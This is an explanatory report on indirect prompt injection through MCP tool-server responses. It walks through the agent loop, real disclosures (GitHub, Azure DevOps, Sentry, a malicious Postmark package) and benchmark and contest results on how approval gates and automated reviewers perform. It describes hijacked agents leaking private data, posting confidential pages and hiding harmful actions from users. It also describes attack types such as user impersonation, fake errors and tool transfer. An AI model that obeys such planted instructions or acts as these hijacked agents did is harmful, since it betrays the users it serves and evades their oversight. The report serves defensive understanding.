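# Prompt injection through tool-server responses, and whether human approval gates can contain it

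## What is a tool server, and how does an agent use what it sends back?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a web search or a company's customer database, and reading what they return. Many of these tools are on tool servers, which are programs, often controlled by a third party, that offer tools to agents and send back results called tool responses. The agent reads both tool responses and its own instructions as text, so anyone who can write part of a response can try to slip new instructions into it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. A common precaution is the approval gate, which holds an action the agent proposes until a person, a fixed rule or another model allows or refuses it.

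Without tools, a language model only produces text. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes a model that suggests a list of steps while guessing at a situation it can't see, and a user who opens the calendar, finds the document and sends the email by hand. Tools spare the user that work, but they also mean the user no longer looks at every step before it happens.

### The agent loop

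Even when a model has tools, it "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. It outputs a structured request, and the application around it, known as the host, carries that request out. For example, if a user asks an assistant whether she needs a coat in New York today, the model can request the weather forecast, and the host gets it.

1. The host assembles a prompt. This contains the developer's standing instructions, a list of the available tools with a description of each, and the user's question.
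2. The model processes the prompt and outputs either a final answer or a proposed call. Here it proposes a call to a weather tool, with "New York" as the location.
3. The host picks up the proposed call and executes it, which in this case means forwarding it to the weather server.
4. The server sends back a tool response: 72°F, partly cloudy.
5. The host adds the response to the end of the prompt and runs the model again on the longer text. The model now answers the user, or proposes another call, and the cycle repeats.

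The loop stops when the model outputs a message without a tool call. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and says an agent could make hundreds of calls before it returns to the user. Each new prompt begins with the entire previous prompt, so text from a server can influence the agent well after the call that fetched it. The model still reads the response from the third call at the fortieth, unless the host has replaced the history with a shorter version, as Codex does when a conversation grows too long.

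Step 3 is important because a proposed call is only text until the host executes it, and the host can decline. For some tools, such as web search, however, Anthropic runs the code on its own machines, and several searches may finish before the developer's application receives anything. The developer usually can't stop those calls individually.

### The Model Context Protocol

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 as an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems. *Breaking the Protocol*, a security analysis of the standard (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026), reports that there were more than 5,000 community-built servers by January 2026.

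MCP has three roles. The host is the application the user sees. The server is the program that offers the tools, and it may run on the user's machine or on somebody else's. The client is a component inside the host that maintains the connection to one server, so the host needs a separate client for each server. The official overview, Model Context Protocol (2026), uses the code editor Visual Studio Code as its example of a host. The editor might connect to Sentry's remote server through one client and to a local server that reads and writes files through another.

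To use a tool, the client first sends a `tools/list` request, and the server answers with a list of its tools. Each entry has a name, a description, and a schema, which is a formal statement of the inputs the tool accepts. The host merges the lists from all its servers into one registry and gives it to the model. When the model proposes a call, the client sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and the inputs. The New York example comes from the protocol's specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), where the tool is `get_weather` and the response is a few words of plain text.

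Responses can also hold images, audio, links to further material or whole embedded files. Some are error messages, which are text from the server like any other. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that clients pass errors from a tool's execution to the model so that it can correct its input and retry.

The model reads a tool's description before it makes any call. Yan (2026) points out in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that no central authority checks whether a tool's name and description match what the tool does. A server can also change its tools while the host is running and notify the client, which then typically fetches the new tool list.

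The protocol restricts what a server can learn. Under the design principles in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server should see neither the whole conversation nor the other servers. The full history stays with the host, which also enforces security policy and obtains the user's consent. These limits do not cover what servers send back. Maloyan and Namiot object that the model's context window (the text it can take into account at one time) mixes the outputs of every server without tracking which came from where, so a response from one server can influence a call to another. They analysed an early version of the specification, which the July 2026 release changed a good deal. But MCP still lets each host decide how to manage the text it collects, so a host can track where a passage came from but is not required to.

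### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. It covers attacks on applications that combine a developer's instructions and untrusted content in a single prompt, then trust the output as if the two had been kept separate. In direct prompt injection, the user is the attacker and types something meant to override the developer's instructions. Early cases mostly involved people attacking a chatbot in their own session.

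Applications had begun to retrieve web pages, emails and documents and feed them to a model. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described how an attacker with no account on the target system and no access to it could plant instructions in material the application was likely to retrieve. They named this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it against Bing's GPT-4-powered chat, code-completion tools and test applications of their own. In one demonstration, text hidden from human visitors to a web page was enough to affect the assistant in the browser's sidebar. Greshake and colleagues compared letting a model process retrieved text to letting a computer run arbitrary code.

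A user who injects instructions directly is misusing a tool, but in indirect injection the user is normally the victim and may only have asked for a summary. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains a hidden line telling the model to approve the application. The model treats that line as an instruction, even though the candidate's CV was supplied as data.

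An agent with tools receives the retrieved material as a tool response, whether the server's operator wrote the planted text or the server merely passed it along. A successful attack hijacks the agent, meaning that the agent follows the planted instructions instead of, or alongside, the user's task. While a hijacked recruiting model gives a bad score, a hijacked agent with access to email and files can send emails and delete files.

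### Why a model can take data for instructions

Developers of older software faced a similar problem and largely solved it. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of database code into a form on a website, and the database runs it. Developers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input separately, so the database engine never interprets the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent. As David C explains, a model has no separate channels for data and instructions, because it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens so far. The developer's rules, the user's request and the weather report from New York form one sequence of tokens.

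Hosts label each part of the prompt with its role, and the roles are ranked. According to Bolin, OpenAI's interface gives system messages the highest priority, followed by developer, user and assistant messages. Many agents also have a role for tool output, which the model should use as information and never obey. Anthropic's interface returns tool results in a special type of block inside a user-role message. Developers train models to respect these labels, which helps, but the labels are in the same stream as the text they mark, and nothing outside the model enforces them.

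Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined models' internal activity to see how well that learning holds up. They wrapped identical passages in the markers of different roles and trained simple classifiers to identify the role from that activity. Since the passages were the same, the classifiers could detect only the effect of the markers. They then applied the classifiers to text whose style disagreed with its marker, such as a tool response phrased like a user's command. The classifiers assigned the text to the role it imitated. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this role confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

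That correlation does not by itself show that confusion about roles causes hijacks. The GPT-5 models that Ye and colleagues attacked in the same work also have newer successors, so the percentages may have changed. The finding does fit the architecture, and it would explain why a model can do well on known attacks but fail on new ones. The model may have memorised what typical attacks look like without being able to tell reliably who is speaking.

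It is unclear whether prompt injection can ever be eliminated. David C thinks that developers may never eliminate it the way parameterised queries eliminated SQL injection, and advises them to limit the damage it can do. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) agrees that delimiters and role labels create no hard security boundary today, but treats a stronger boundary as a research goal. Candidates range from blocks of text the model cannot act on to a policy engine outside the model. For now, anyone deploying an agent has to assume that some planted instructions will get through.

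### The approval gate and four measures

An approval gate sits between steps 2 and 3 of the loop, after the model proposes a call and before the host executes it. By then the agent may already have read the planted text and followed it, so the gate is meant to block the resulting action.

A human approval gate is optional. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a human should always be able to deny a call, but it does not prescribe how, and a host can comply with the protocol without asking anyone. Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* documents a ready-made component that runs tools automatically when the model calls them, and instructs developers who want human approval to write the loop themselves. Another option is a proxy, a separate program between the agent and the server that checks each call before forwarding it. Yan built an experimental gate this way.

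Judging a gate requires counts, and the ones here are invented. Over a month, attackers make 200 attempts to hijack an agent through tool responses. The agent ignores 150 of them. The other 50 succeed, and each leads the agent to propose one harmful action. The agent also proposes 950 harmless actions. All 1,000 proposals go to the gate for approval, and every harmful action it allows has the effect the attacker wanted.

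| Proposed actions | Gate refuses | Gate allows | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless | 19 | 931 | 950 |
| All | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

- The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that end in the harmful effect the attacker wanted: 10 of 200, or 5%.
- The catch rate is the share of harmful proposed actions that the gate refuses: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- The miss rate is the rest of the harmful proposed actions: 10 of 50, or 20%.
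- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless proposed actions that the gate refuses: 19 of 950, or 2%.

The attack success rate has a different denominator from the catch and miss rates, and this is easy to trip over. It depends on the agent as well as on the gate. In the example, a quarter of the attempts hijack the agent and the gate misses a fifth of the harmful actions that result, and

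$$0.25 \times 0.20 = 0.05.$$

An agent that fell for only 10% of attempts, behind a gate that missed half of the harmful actions, would have the same 5% attack success rate. A test of the first agent without a gate would have found a rate of 25%. A low rate may therefore reflect a good gate, a resistant agent or some of each, and interpreting it requires knowing which part of the system the experimenters tested. If an attacker can make ten independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%.

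The two per cent false-positive rate also needs careful reading, because 19 of the 59 refusals in the table, about a third, stopped something harmless. Most agents presumably face far fewer attacks than this one did. If only one of the month's proposed actions had been harmful, the gate would still have refused 19 harmless ones, so almost all of its refusals would have been mistaken.

A catch rate alone is also easy to inflate, because a gate that refuses everything catches every attack but leaves the agent useless. Yan therefore measured both how much overreach each design blocked and how many of the actions the task required still went through. The test was a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user's task authorised.

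## How can a tool server's response hijack an agent?

Planted text can get into a tool response in three ways. An attacker may build a malicious server and persuade people to install it. Someone, perhaps the publisher, may modify a legitimate server to return planted text. Or a legitimate server may relay text that an outsider wrote, such as a support ticket, web page or bug report. The third way requires the least from the attacker, who only needs to put text where an agent will later read it.

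### One request, step by step

Suppose the support manager of a furniture shop asks an agent to summarise the morning's tickets. The host connects the agent to three honest servers, one each for support tickets, the customer database and email. Overnight, an attacker used the shop's public contact form to submit a ticket containing an instruction meant to get the shop's customer list sent to the attacker. The table traces the request, assuming the hijack succeeds and nobody stops a call.

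| Step | Manager | Host | Model's context | Ticket server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The manager asks for a summary. | Knows what she wants but has not read the tickets. | Has her request and the tool lists of all three servers. | Contains the request and the tool lists. | Stores the attacker's ticket among the others. Has no information about the request. |
| 2. The model proposes fetching the tickets, and the host makes the call. | May see a notice that the agent is fetching tickets. | Has a call that fits the request. | Now includes the call. | Receives a query for open tickets, without the manager's wording. |
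| 3. The ticket server responds. | Usually sees none of the raw text. | Has the text and can record which server sent it. | Now includes the planted instruction as well as the manager's request. | Has returned the tickets as their authors wrote them. |
| 4. The model proposes fetching the customer list, and the host makes the call. | May see a call to a tool she uses every day. | Has a valid call to an approved tool. | Now includes the customer list. | Receives nothing. |
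| 5. The model proposes an email to the attacker, and the host sends it. | Sees the recipient only if the host displays it. | Has the recipient and the full message before sending. | Now includes the email. | Receives nothing. |
| 6. The model outputs the summary. | Reads an accurate summary of her tickets. | Has handled every call and response. | Contains the whole exchange. | Receives nothing. |

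The manager knows what she authorised but hasn't seen the ticket. The model's context contains both her request and the ticket, but models can't reliably tell a command from text that imitates one. The ticket server may have a record that a stranger submitted the ticket, but it can't access the manager's request. Only the host handles the request, every response and every proposed call before the call takes effect, and the protocol doesn't require it to compare them.

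An attacker who had built or altered the ticket server could have made it return the same words, and the model's context would then have been the same from step 3 onwards.

### How one server's response reaches another server's tools

MCP keeps servers apart, so the ticket server can't query the customer database itself. But the agent already has permission to query it, and a planted instruction only has to get the agent to use that permission. The database server then receives an ordinary query from the manager's account and returns the list.

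Security specialists call this a confused deputy, meaning a program that uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. In April 2025 Luca Beurer-Kellner, of the security company Invariant Labs, demonstrated it with a fake tool for adding two numbers. The tool's description contained an instruction about a separate, legitimate email tool, and the agent sent emails to the attacker's address even when the user had named a different recipient. Beurer-Kellner does not say how many attempts were made, so the experiment shows only that the attack is possible. The attack worked because the model read both tools' descriptions together, and Beurer-Kellner warns that tool responses can carry the same kind of instruction.

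To steal data this way, an attacker needs an agent that can read private data, takes in text the attacker controls, and can send information out. Researchers call this combination the "lethal trifecta" (Underhill, 2026, *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*). In the furniture shop, each part comes from a different server, so someone who reviewed the three servers one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them.

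### Honest servers that relay an outsider's text

GitHub stores software projects in public and private repositories, and anyone with an account can normally file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public one. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration on an account with a public repository and several private ones. The researchers planted an instruction in an issue on the public repository, then asked an agent running Claude 4 Opus to look through the open issues. The agent read the issue, fetched material from the private repositories, and published it in a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public repository, where anyone could read it. The material included the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

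GitHub's official server worked as designed throughout, so Invariant Labs argues that GitHub can't fix the problem by patching it. Claude Desktop, the application used in the demonstration, asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs says many users choose to always allow calls.

Invariant Labs sells protection against such attacks and ran this attack on an account it had prepared. But GitHub (2025) also acknowledged the danger when it added scanning for leaked credentials to its server in August 2025, warning that public issues and comments can contain instructions that trick agents into disclosing credentials. The scanning looks for secrets such as access tokens, so it presumably would not have blocked a salary.

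In the GitHub demonstration, an owner who opened the issue could have read the planted text. In July 2026, Manifold Security disclosed a case in which the text was hidden from human reviewers. It involved Microsoft's official server for Azure DevOps, a service for managing software projects. According to Underhill, an attacker with access to one project could put an instruction in a pull request's description that the web page did not display but the server still returned to the agent. When a developer asked an agent to review the pull request, the agent used the developer's permissions to retrieve confidential pages from a project the attacker couldn't open, then posted them on the attacker's pull request.

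Microsoft had already given this server a partial defence called spotlighting, which marks untrusted content so that a model can better distinguish it from instructions. The tools that returned wiki pages and build information used it, but the tool that returned pull request descriptions did not. The researchers who found the gap cautioned that spotlighting makes such attacks harder but does not rule them out.

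The GitHub and Azure DevOps findings were both proofs of concept, but Tenet Security produced evidence from working companies. It reported the case in June 2026 to Sentry, a service that collects error reports from software. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* describes how a fake bug report led coding agents to run an attacker's code on developers' machines, with the developers' privileges. According to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*, agents at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code. Tenet also identified 2,388 organisations with exposed Sentry credentials, but the two figures don't give a success rate, because that would require knowing how many of those organisations had an agent that read a fake report.

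### Servers that an attacker builds or alters

An attacker who controls a server can write its responses directly. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who can change every part of the tools on a malicious server and publish them through a third-party platform, but can't alter the model or intercept what the user types.

Beurer-Kellner says a server can start out harmless, so people may install it even though few would knowingly install a malicious one. In a rug pull, a developer publishes a useful tool, waits until people rely on it and then changes it.

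Something close to this happened in September 2025 with a package that imitated the official server of Postmark, an email service. The security company Koi found that a developer had copied the official server's code and published it as `postmark-mcp` on npm, a public registry of software packages. Koi counted 15 versions that worked properly before version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, also identifies 1.0.16 as the version in which the package became malicious.

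Users seem to have had only days to come to trust the Postmark-MCP package before it was altered, although Koi warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it becomes malicious. Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* reports that the package was published on 15 September and the altered version appeared two days later. The developer may have released the 15 clean versions to prepare for the theft, in which case the server was malicious from the start. Koi couldn't establish a motive because the developer did not reply.

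The scale is also uncertain. Koi reached its figure of about 300 affected organisations by guessing that a fifth of one week's 1,500 downloads were in active use. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* counts more than 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared from npm. Removal did not affect copies already installed.

In the Postmark case, the server's own code copied the emails, without any prompt injection. The agent proposed only the calls its users wanted, so a person approving them would have seen nothing wrong.

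Microsoft (2026) illustrates a known attack pattern with an example in which an altered server hijacks an agent. Microsoft names no victim. A finance team connects an agent to its supplier records and to a third-party server that checks suppliers' bank details. The team approves the third-party server without a separate security review. A later update leaves the tool's name and user-facing summary unchanged but adds an instruction to its description.

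When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent collects 30 unpaid invoices and includes a summary of them in its call to the checking server. The server returns a plausible answer and forwards the summary to the attacker. The data leaves as an input to a tool the team has approved, so the attacker doesn't need an email tool or a public web page. Unlike in the Postmark case, a gate that displayed the full inputs would at least show that data was leaving.

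### Responses compared with tool descriptions

In Microsoft's scenario, the instruction is in a tool description, which the model reads before it proposes any call. A malicious description can therefore influence a session even if the agent never uses the tool. A response reaches the model only after the agent calls the tool, but it can then affect every later step.

More attackers can insert text into a tool server's responses than into its tool descriptions. An attacker normally needs control of the server or its code to change a description, but a response can include text from anyone whose writing the server retrieves. If the server reads from a public GitHub repository, nearly anyone can supply that text.

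Users often see neither a tool's description nor the server's responses. In Beurer-Kellner's experiments, the code editor Cursor indicated that a tool existed but did not show the user its description. Zhang and colleagues observe that the exchanges between agent and server are also often hidden from the user. A host could display both in full, but long responses would take time to read, and people use agents largely so that they don't have to read them.

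A reviewer can inspect a tool's description before anyone uses the tool and compare it with the next version, but can't inspect the response to a call that hasn't happened yet. Zhang and colleagues point out that a tool's name, description and inputs can all look legitimate while the attack appears only in what the tool returns. A malicious server could also send clean responses during testing.

Even an honest server has no settled way to warn the host that part of a response came from an unknown third party. The Model Context Protocol documentation lists a draft proposal for trust and sensitivity labels, but treats whether responses should carry them as an open question.

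### The attack types in MCP Security Bench

MCP Security Bench, a set of tests for agents that use MCP, covers both carriers. Zhang and colleagues sort attacks by the stage at which they act: planning, when the model reads the tool list and chooses a tool; invocation, when it fills in the inputs for a call; and response handling, when it reads the tool's response.

Three basic types of attack occur during planning. Name collision gives a malicious tool almost the same name as a legitimate one. Preference manipulation adds advertising to a tool's description so that the model will choose that tool over others. The third type, which Zhang and colleagues call prompt injection, places an instruction in the description, as in Microsoft's scenario.

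The only invocation type is the out-of-scope parameter, an input the tool doesn't need. One altered tool in the benchmark looks up details of national parks but also has an input for the name of the language model calling it. The agent discloses the name when it completes the call.

Four types act on response handling:

- In user impersonation, the response contains text written as if the user had typed it, giving the agent a new and more urgent task.
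- In a false error, the tool reports a failure that never happened and makes obeying the attacker's instruction a condition of getting the result. Genuine errors often contain advice on how to correct a call, so an agent can't simply ignore every response that asks it to do something.
- In tool transfer, the response directs the agent to a second tool, which carries out the attack. The tool that the agent called first only makes the referral.
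- In retrieval injection, an honest tool fetches material in which an attacker has planted an instruction. The furniture shop's ticket is an example.

Name collision, preference manipulation and tool transfer only lead the agent to a malicious tool, so the benchmark pairs each with an attack type that does the harm. In one pairing, an advertisement in its description gets the agent to choose the tool, and the tool's response then impersonates the user. The benchmark's 12 attack types are seven combinations and the five types that can do harm alone.

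Zhang and colleagues ran the attacks through working tools instead of simulating the tools' output. They altered 304 genuine tools to produce 405 attack tools, then combined these with 65 ordinary user tasks and six harmful goals, such as changing stored data, to make 2,000 test cases. They counted an attack as successful if the agent's workspace showed the effect the attacker wanted. All 12 types of attack succeeded at least some of the time against at least some of the ten models tested.

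The categories overlap somewhat because user impersonation and false errors are defined by how the text is disguised, while retrieval injection is defined by where it came from. An outsider's ticket, like a malicious server's response, could imitate a user or an error message, and Tenet's fake bug report came close to doing so.

Retrieval injection is also the only one of the 12 types in which a benign tool delivers the instruction. The GitHub, Azure DevOps and Sentry disclosures all involved benign servers. An average across the benchmark therefore mostly measures resistance to malicious servers, and may be a poor guide to how an agent would handle a stranger's text returned by a benign one.

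## How often do these attacks succeed?

In tests published in 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 followed fewer than 1% of the planted instructions in one evaluation and 91% in another, which used different attacks. A success rate therefore means little unless readers know how the testers made their attacks and what they counted as a success.

### Two benchmarks from 2025

The first large tests of agents on MCP used fixed sets of attacks. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested only attacks placed in tool descriptions. They took 45 working servers with 353 tools and gave the agent one extra tool whose description contained a harmful instruction. They then made an ordinary request, such as creating a file. An attack succeeded if the agent proposed using one of the server's legitimate tools to carry out the harmful instruction.

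Over 1,348 test cases, the average success rate was 36.5%. It ranged from 5.1% for Alibaba's Qwen3-14b, with its reasoning mode off, to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Agents almost never refused outright, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in just under 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the agent had usually carried on with the user's request. The most effective attacks changed one input of a tool call the user had asked for, such as the recipient of an email, and succeeded 46.7% of the time.

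Wang and colleagues ended each test when the model proposed a tool call, so their figures are closer to the share of attacks that would reach an approval gate than to the share that would get past one. The figures also don't carry over to tool responses. When the researchers took instructions that an older benchmark plants in tool responses and moved them into tool descriptions, the attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time on one version of Qwen3, compared with 41.8% for instructions written for descriptions.

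MCP Security Bench does cover attacks through tool responses. Zhang and colleagues found an average success rate of 40.35% across the whole benchmark. Among the response attacks, user impersonation succeeded 45.69% of the time, false errors 39.21% and retrieval injection 20%. The highest rate, 76.5%, was for the out-of-scope parameter attack, which raises the overall average but involves no planted instruction.

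The 20% success rate for retrieval injection is closest to the furniture shop's case, and it is probably too low. The attack never succeeded against five of the ten models, but those five called the tools that the user's task required in at most 10% of these cases, so they may seldom have fetched the planted text. The other five models averaged 40%. The sample is also small, because the published rates are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 cases per model. Against GPT-5, the success rate was 0.33% for user impersonation and 1.31% for false errors, but 30% for retrieval injection, or apparently six cases in 20.

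Both benchmarks suggested that more capable models were easier to hijack. In MCPTox, turning on reasoning raised Qwen3-8b's attack success rate from 14.0% to 41.8%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to capable models being better at using tools and following instructions, including an attacker's. Later tests don't support the pattern as a general rule, and the models in both benchmarks are now old. *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* (Song, Dai and Tao, 2026) still used attacks from both benchmarks to test a new defence.

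### Public contests

People who attack a model by hand can change their approach when an attack fails. The security company Gray Swan has organised contests for such attackers, with prize money. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on one with 464 participants and 13 models. Participants received feedback as they worked, and the organisers hid the models' names so that nobody could target a favourite. The 271,588 chats included 8,648 successful attacks, or about 3%.

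The contest defined success more strictly than the benchmarks did, requiring the agent both to take the harmful action and to conceal it from the user. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), Gray Swan's own account, reports success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models available at the time. Within the Claude family, however, the more capable models were harder to hijack. Dziemian concludes that how a developer trains a model matters more than the model's general ability.

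The 0.5% success rate includes all the failed attempts people made while searching for attacks that worked, but a working attack can be reused. Gray Swan reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model, and those that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the others 44% to 81% of the time. Participants also kept finding new attacks at a roughly constant rate until the contest closed, so a longer contest would presumably have produced more.

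Gray Swan now repeats the contest and builds a benchmark from the attacks that transfer best between models. Anthropic published results from it in July 2026 in the Claude Opus 5 system card, the testing report released with the model. The benchmark then had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With 15 attempts, the chance of at least one success rose to 2.0% for Opus 5 and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

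Those figures rise more slowly than they would if attempts were independent. At 3.1% each, 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 38% of the time. The slower rise is probably because some attacks work repeatedly on a given model while others never do.

By September the benchmark had grown to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, and Opus 5's rate at 15 attempts was 4.8%, more than twice the July figure. Part of the increase may be due to a safety filter that now diverted some requests to an older model. In the same results, Anthropic reported 1.0% for its newer Claude Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company. Most other models were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their defences against prompt injection, but other companies' models may have had such defences switched on.

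The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the developer Reflection, lists rounds of these contests up to August 2026. It also describes a three-week contest with large prizes, in which people attack agents that companies sell. The report calls this contest the largest and most realistic so far.

### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

Trajectory Labs tested the same agents with and without an automated reviewer, a model that allows or refuses proposed actions in place of a person. Anthropic commissioned the evaluation and published the results in August 2026, when it made its own reviewer the default for many users of its coding agent, Claude Code.

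Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test by Trajectory Labs, which prepared 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each ten times, for 720 attempts. The agents were Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in the versions available on 17 July. Both used the same MCP tools for controlling a web browser. An attack succeeded if it led to an action that would have harmed a real user irreversibly, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud.

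| Agent and model | Success rate without a reviewer | Success rate with a reviewer |
|---|---:|---:|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0.09% (average) | 0% |

OpenAI's reviewer stopped about 70% of the attacks on Codex that would otherwise have succeeded. Anthropic's reviewer is much harder to judge from the Claude figures, because the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks and the reviewer had almost nothing to catch. The average attack success rate across the three models was 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts.

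A different test in the July system card is better evidence that Anthropic's safeguards add protection. Anthropic ran attacks by professional red-teamers (people hired to test a system by attacking it) in 129 browser scenarios. Without safeguards, 29.7% of attempts against Claude Mythos 5 succeeded. With auto mode, which combines the reviewer with probes that scan tool responses for planted instructions, none succeeded. The test doesn't show how much of that improvement came from the reviewer and how much from the probes.

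The comparison between the two companies is limited because Trajectory Labs optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model outside the test. The attacks were not tailored to GPT-5.6 Sol, the newer Claude models or either reviewer. It is hard to tell which company this favoured. Attacks developed on one Claude model might work better on other Claude models, but Anthropic may also have fixed some of Opus 4.7's weaknesses in later models.

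Trajectory Labs also left out the safeguards built into the companies' own browser extensions, so customers using those extensions might see different rates. Both products have also changed. Anthropic acknowledges that OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer the week before the results came out and that this could change the results. Anthropic paid for the evaluation and sells one of the two products.

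Even if the count of zero successes in 720 attempts is accurate, the true success rate could be above zero. If the attempts were independent, a true rate of 0.4% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. But the test ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and repeats of the same attack tend to end the same way. If each scenario counts only once, a true rate of about 4% would produce no successes about as often. Both figures apply only to attacks like the ones in the test.

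### Fixed attack sets and attackers who adapt

The success rate can vary widely with the choice of attacks. *IssueTrojanBench* (2026) tested coding agents on malicious bug reports and related material, and the attacks succeeded in 66.5% of 4,176 runs. They succeeded 41.1% of the time against Claude Code, running the older Sonnet 4.6, and 79.2% of the time against the desktop version of Codex. Attacks that tampered with the outside software a project relies on succeeded 96.6% of the time, while attempts to overload the computer succeeded 24.9% of the time. A benchmark with more overload attacks would have made every agent look safer.

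A more basic problem affects any fixed set, however well chosen. Suppose a benchmark contains attacks $a_1, \dots, a_n$, and attack $a_i$ succeeds against a given agent with probability $p(a_i)$. The benchmark estimates the average,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(a_i),$$

but an attacker who can practise is looking for the best attack available, with success probability

$$\max_{a} p(a),$$

where $a$ ranges over everything the attacker might try, including attacks nobody has put in a benchmark. An average over some attacks can never exceed the maximum over all of them. A high rate on a fixed set therefore proves that an agent is vulnerable, but a low rate puts no upper limit on what a determined attacker could achieve.

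Developers can also train a model on known attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes how OpenAI trained a model to find attacks, then used those attacks to strengthen GPT-5.6. One technique had succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but succeeded less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. This drop doesn't show how Sol would handle a technique that OpenAI's attacking model never found.

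The September system card has the clearest measurement of the gap. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, learns from its successes and failures. Anthropic reported results for two versions of Shade on the same 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan had trained the second version for longer and on a wider variety of attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the models reasoned before acting.

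| Model | Earlier Shade | Earlier Shade, with probes | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |

In the same scenarios, a stronger version of the Shade attacker raised the attack success rate against Opus 5 from under 3% to over 90%. The probes stopped most of those attempts, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios.

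These numbers are hard to interpret because the safety filter passed many requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. With the earlier Shade, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests meant for Opus 5 that received a valid response. Sonnet 5 is a cleaner comparison because it answered all of its own requests in that test, and its rate rose about 65-fold. Every successful attack in Fable 5.1's row went through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself under the stronger Shade led to a hijack. But Shade was trained on earlier models, so an attacker who practised on Fable 5.1 might do better.

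Anthropic considers the stronger Shade a stress test and thinks real attackers have a harder task, because they usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking and repeated attempts make detection more likely. That argument is reasonable for a company's private agent but weaker for a product on general sale, because an attacker can buy a subscription and practise on their own account, where the victim will never see the failed attempts.

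Trajectory Labs' evaluation was announced as having found no attack that beat Claude Code's auto mode. Within three weeks of the announcement, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that did, against Claude Code running Opus 5. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) reports that Rehberger put its success rate at 80%. An attacker needs only one attack that works, though a single result can't establish the average success rate across attacks.

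Not all developers publish tests against adaptive attackers. The news site VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services, and gave a robustness score instead of an attack success rate. That score and Anthropic's figures come from different tests, so buyers can't compare them directly.

### Low rates and many exposures

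The type of task and the number of attempts can matter as much as the model. Anthropic's figures for the older Claude Opus 4.6, as VentureBeat reported them, show no successes in 200 attempts in a coding environment. When the agent operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards on.

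These percentages describe attempts in a test environment, as TechRepublic points out about OpenAI's results, not the chance that a given company will suffer a breach. That chance also depends on how often agents encounter planted instructions in ordinary work, which none of these tests measured.

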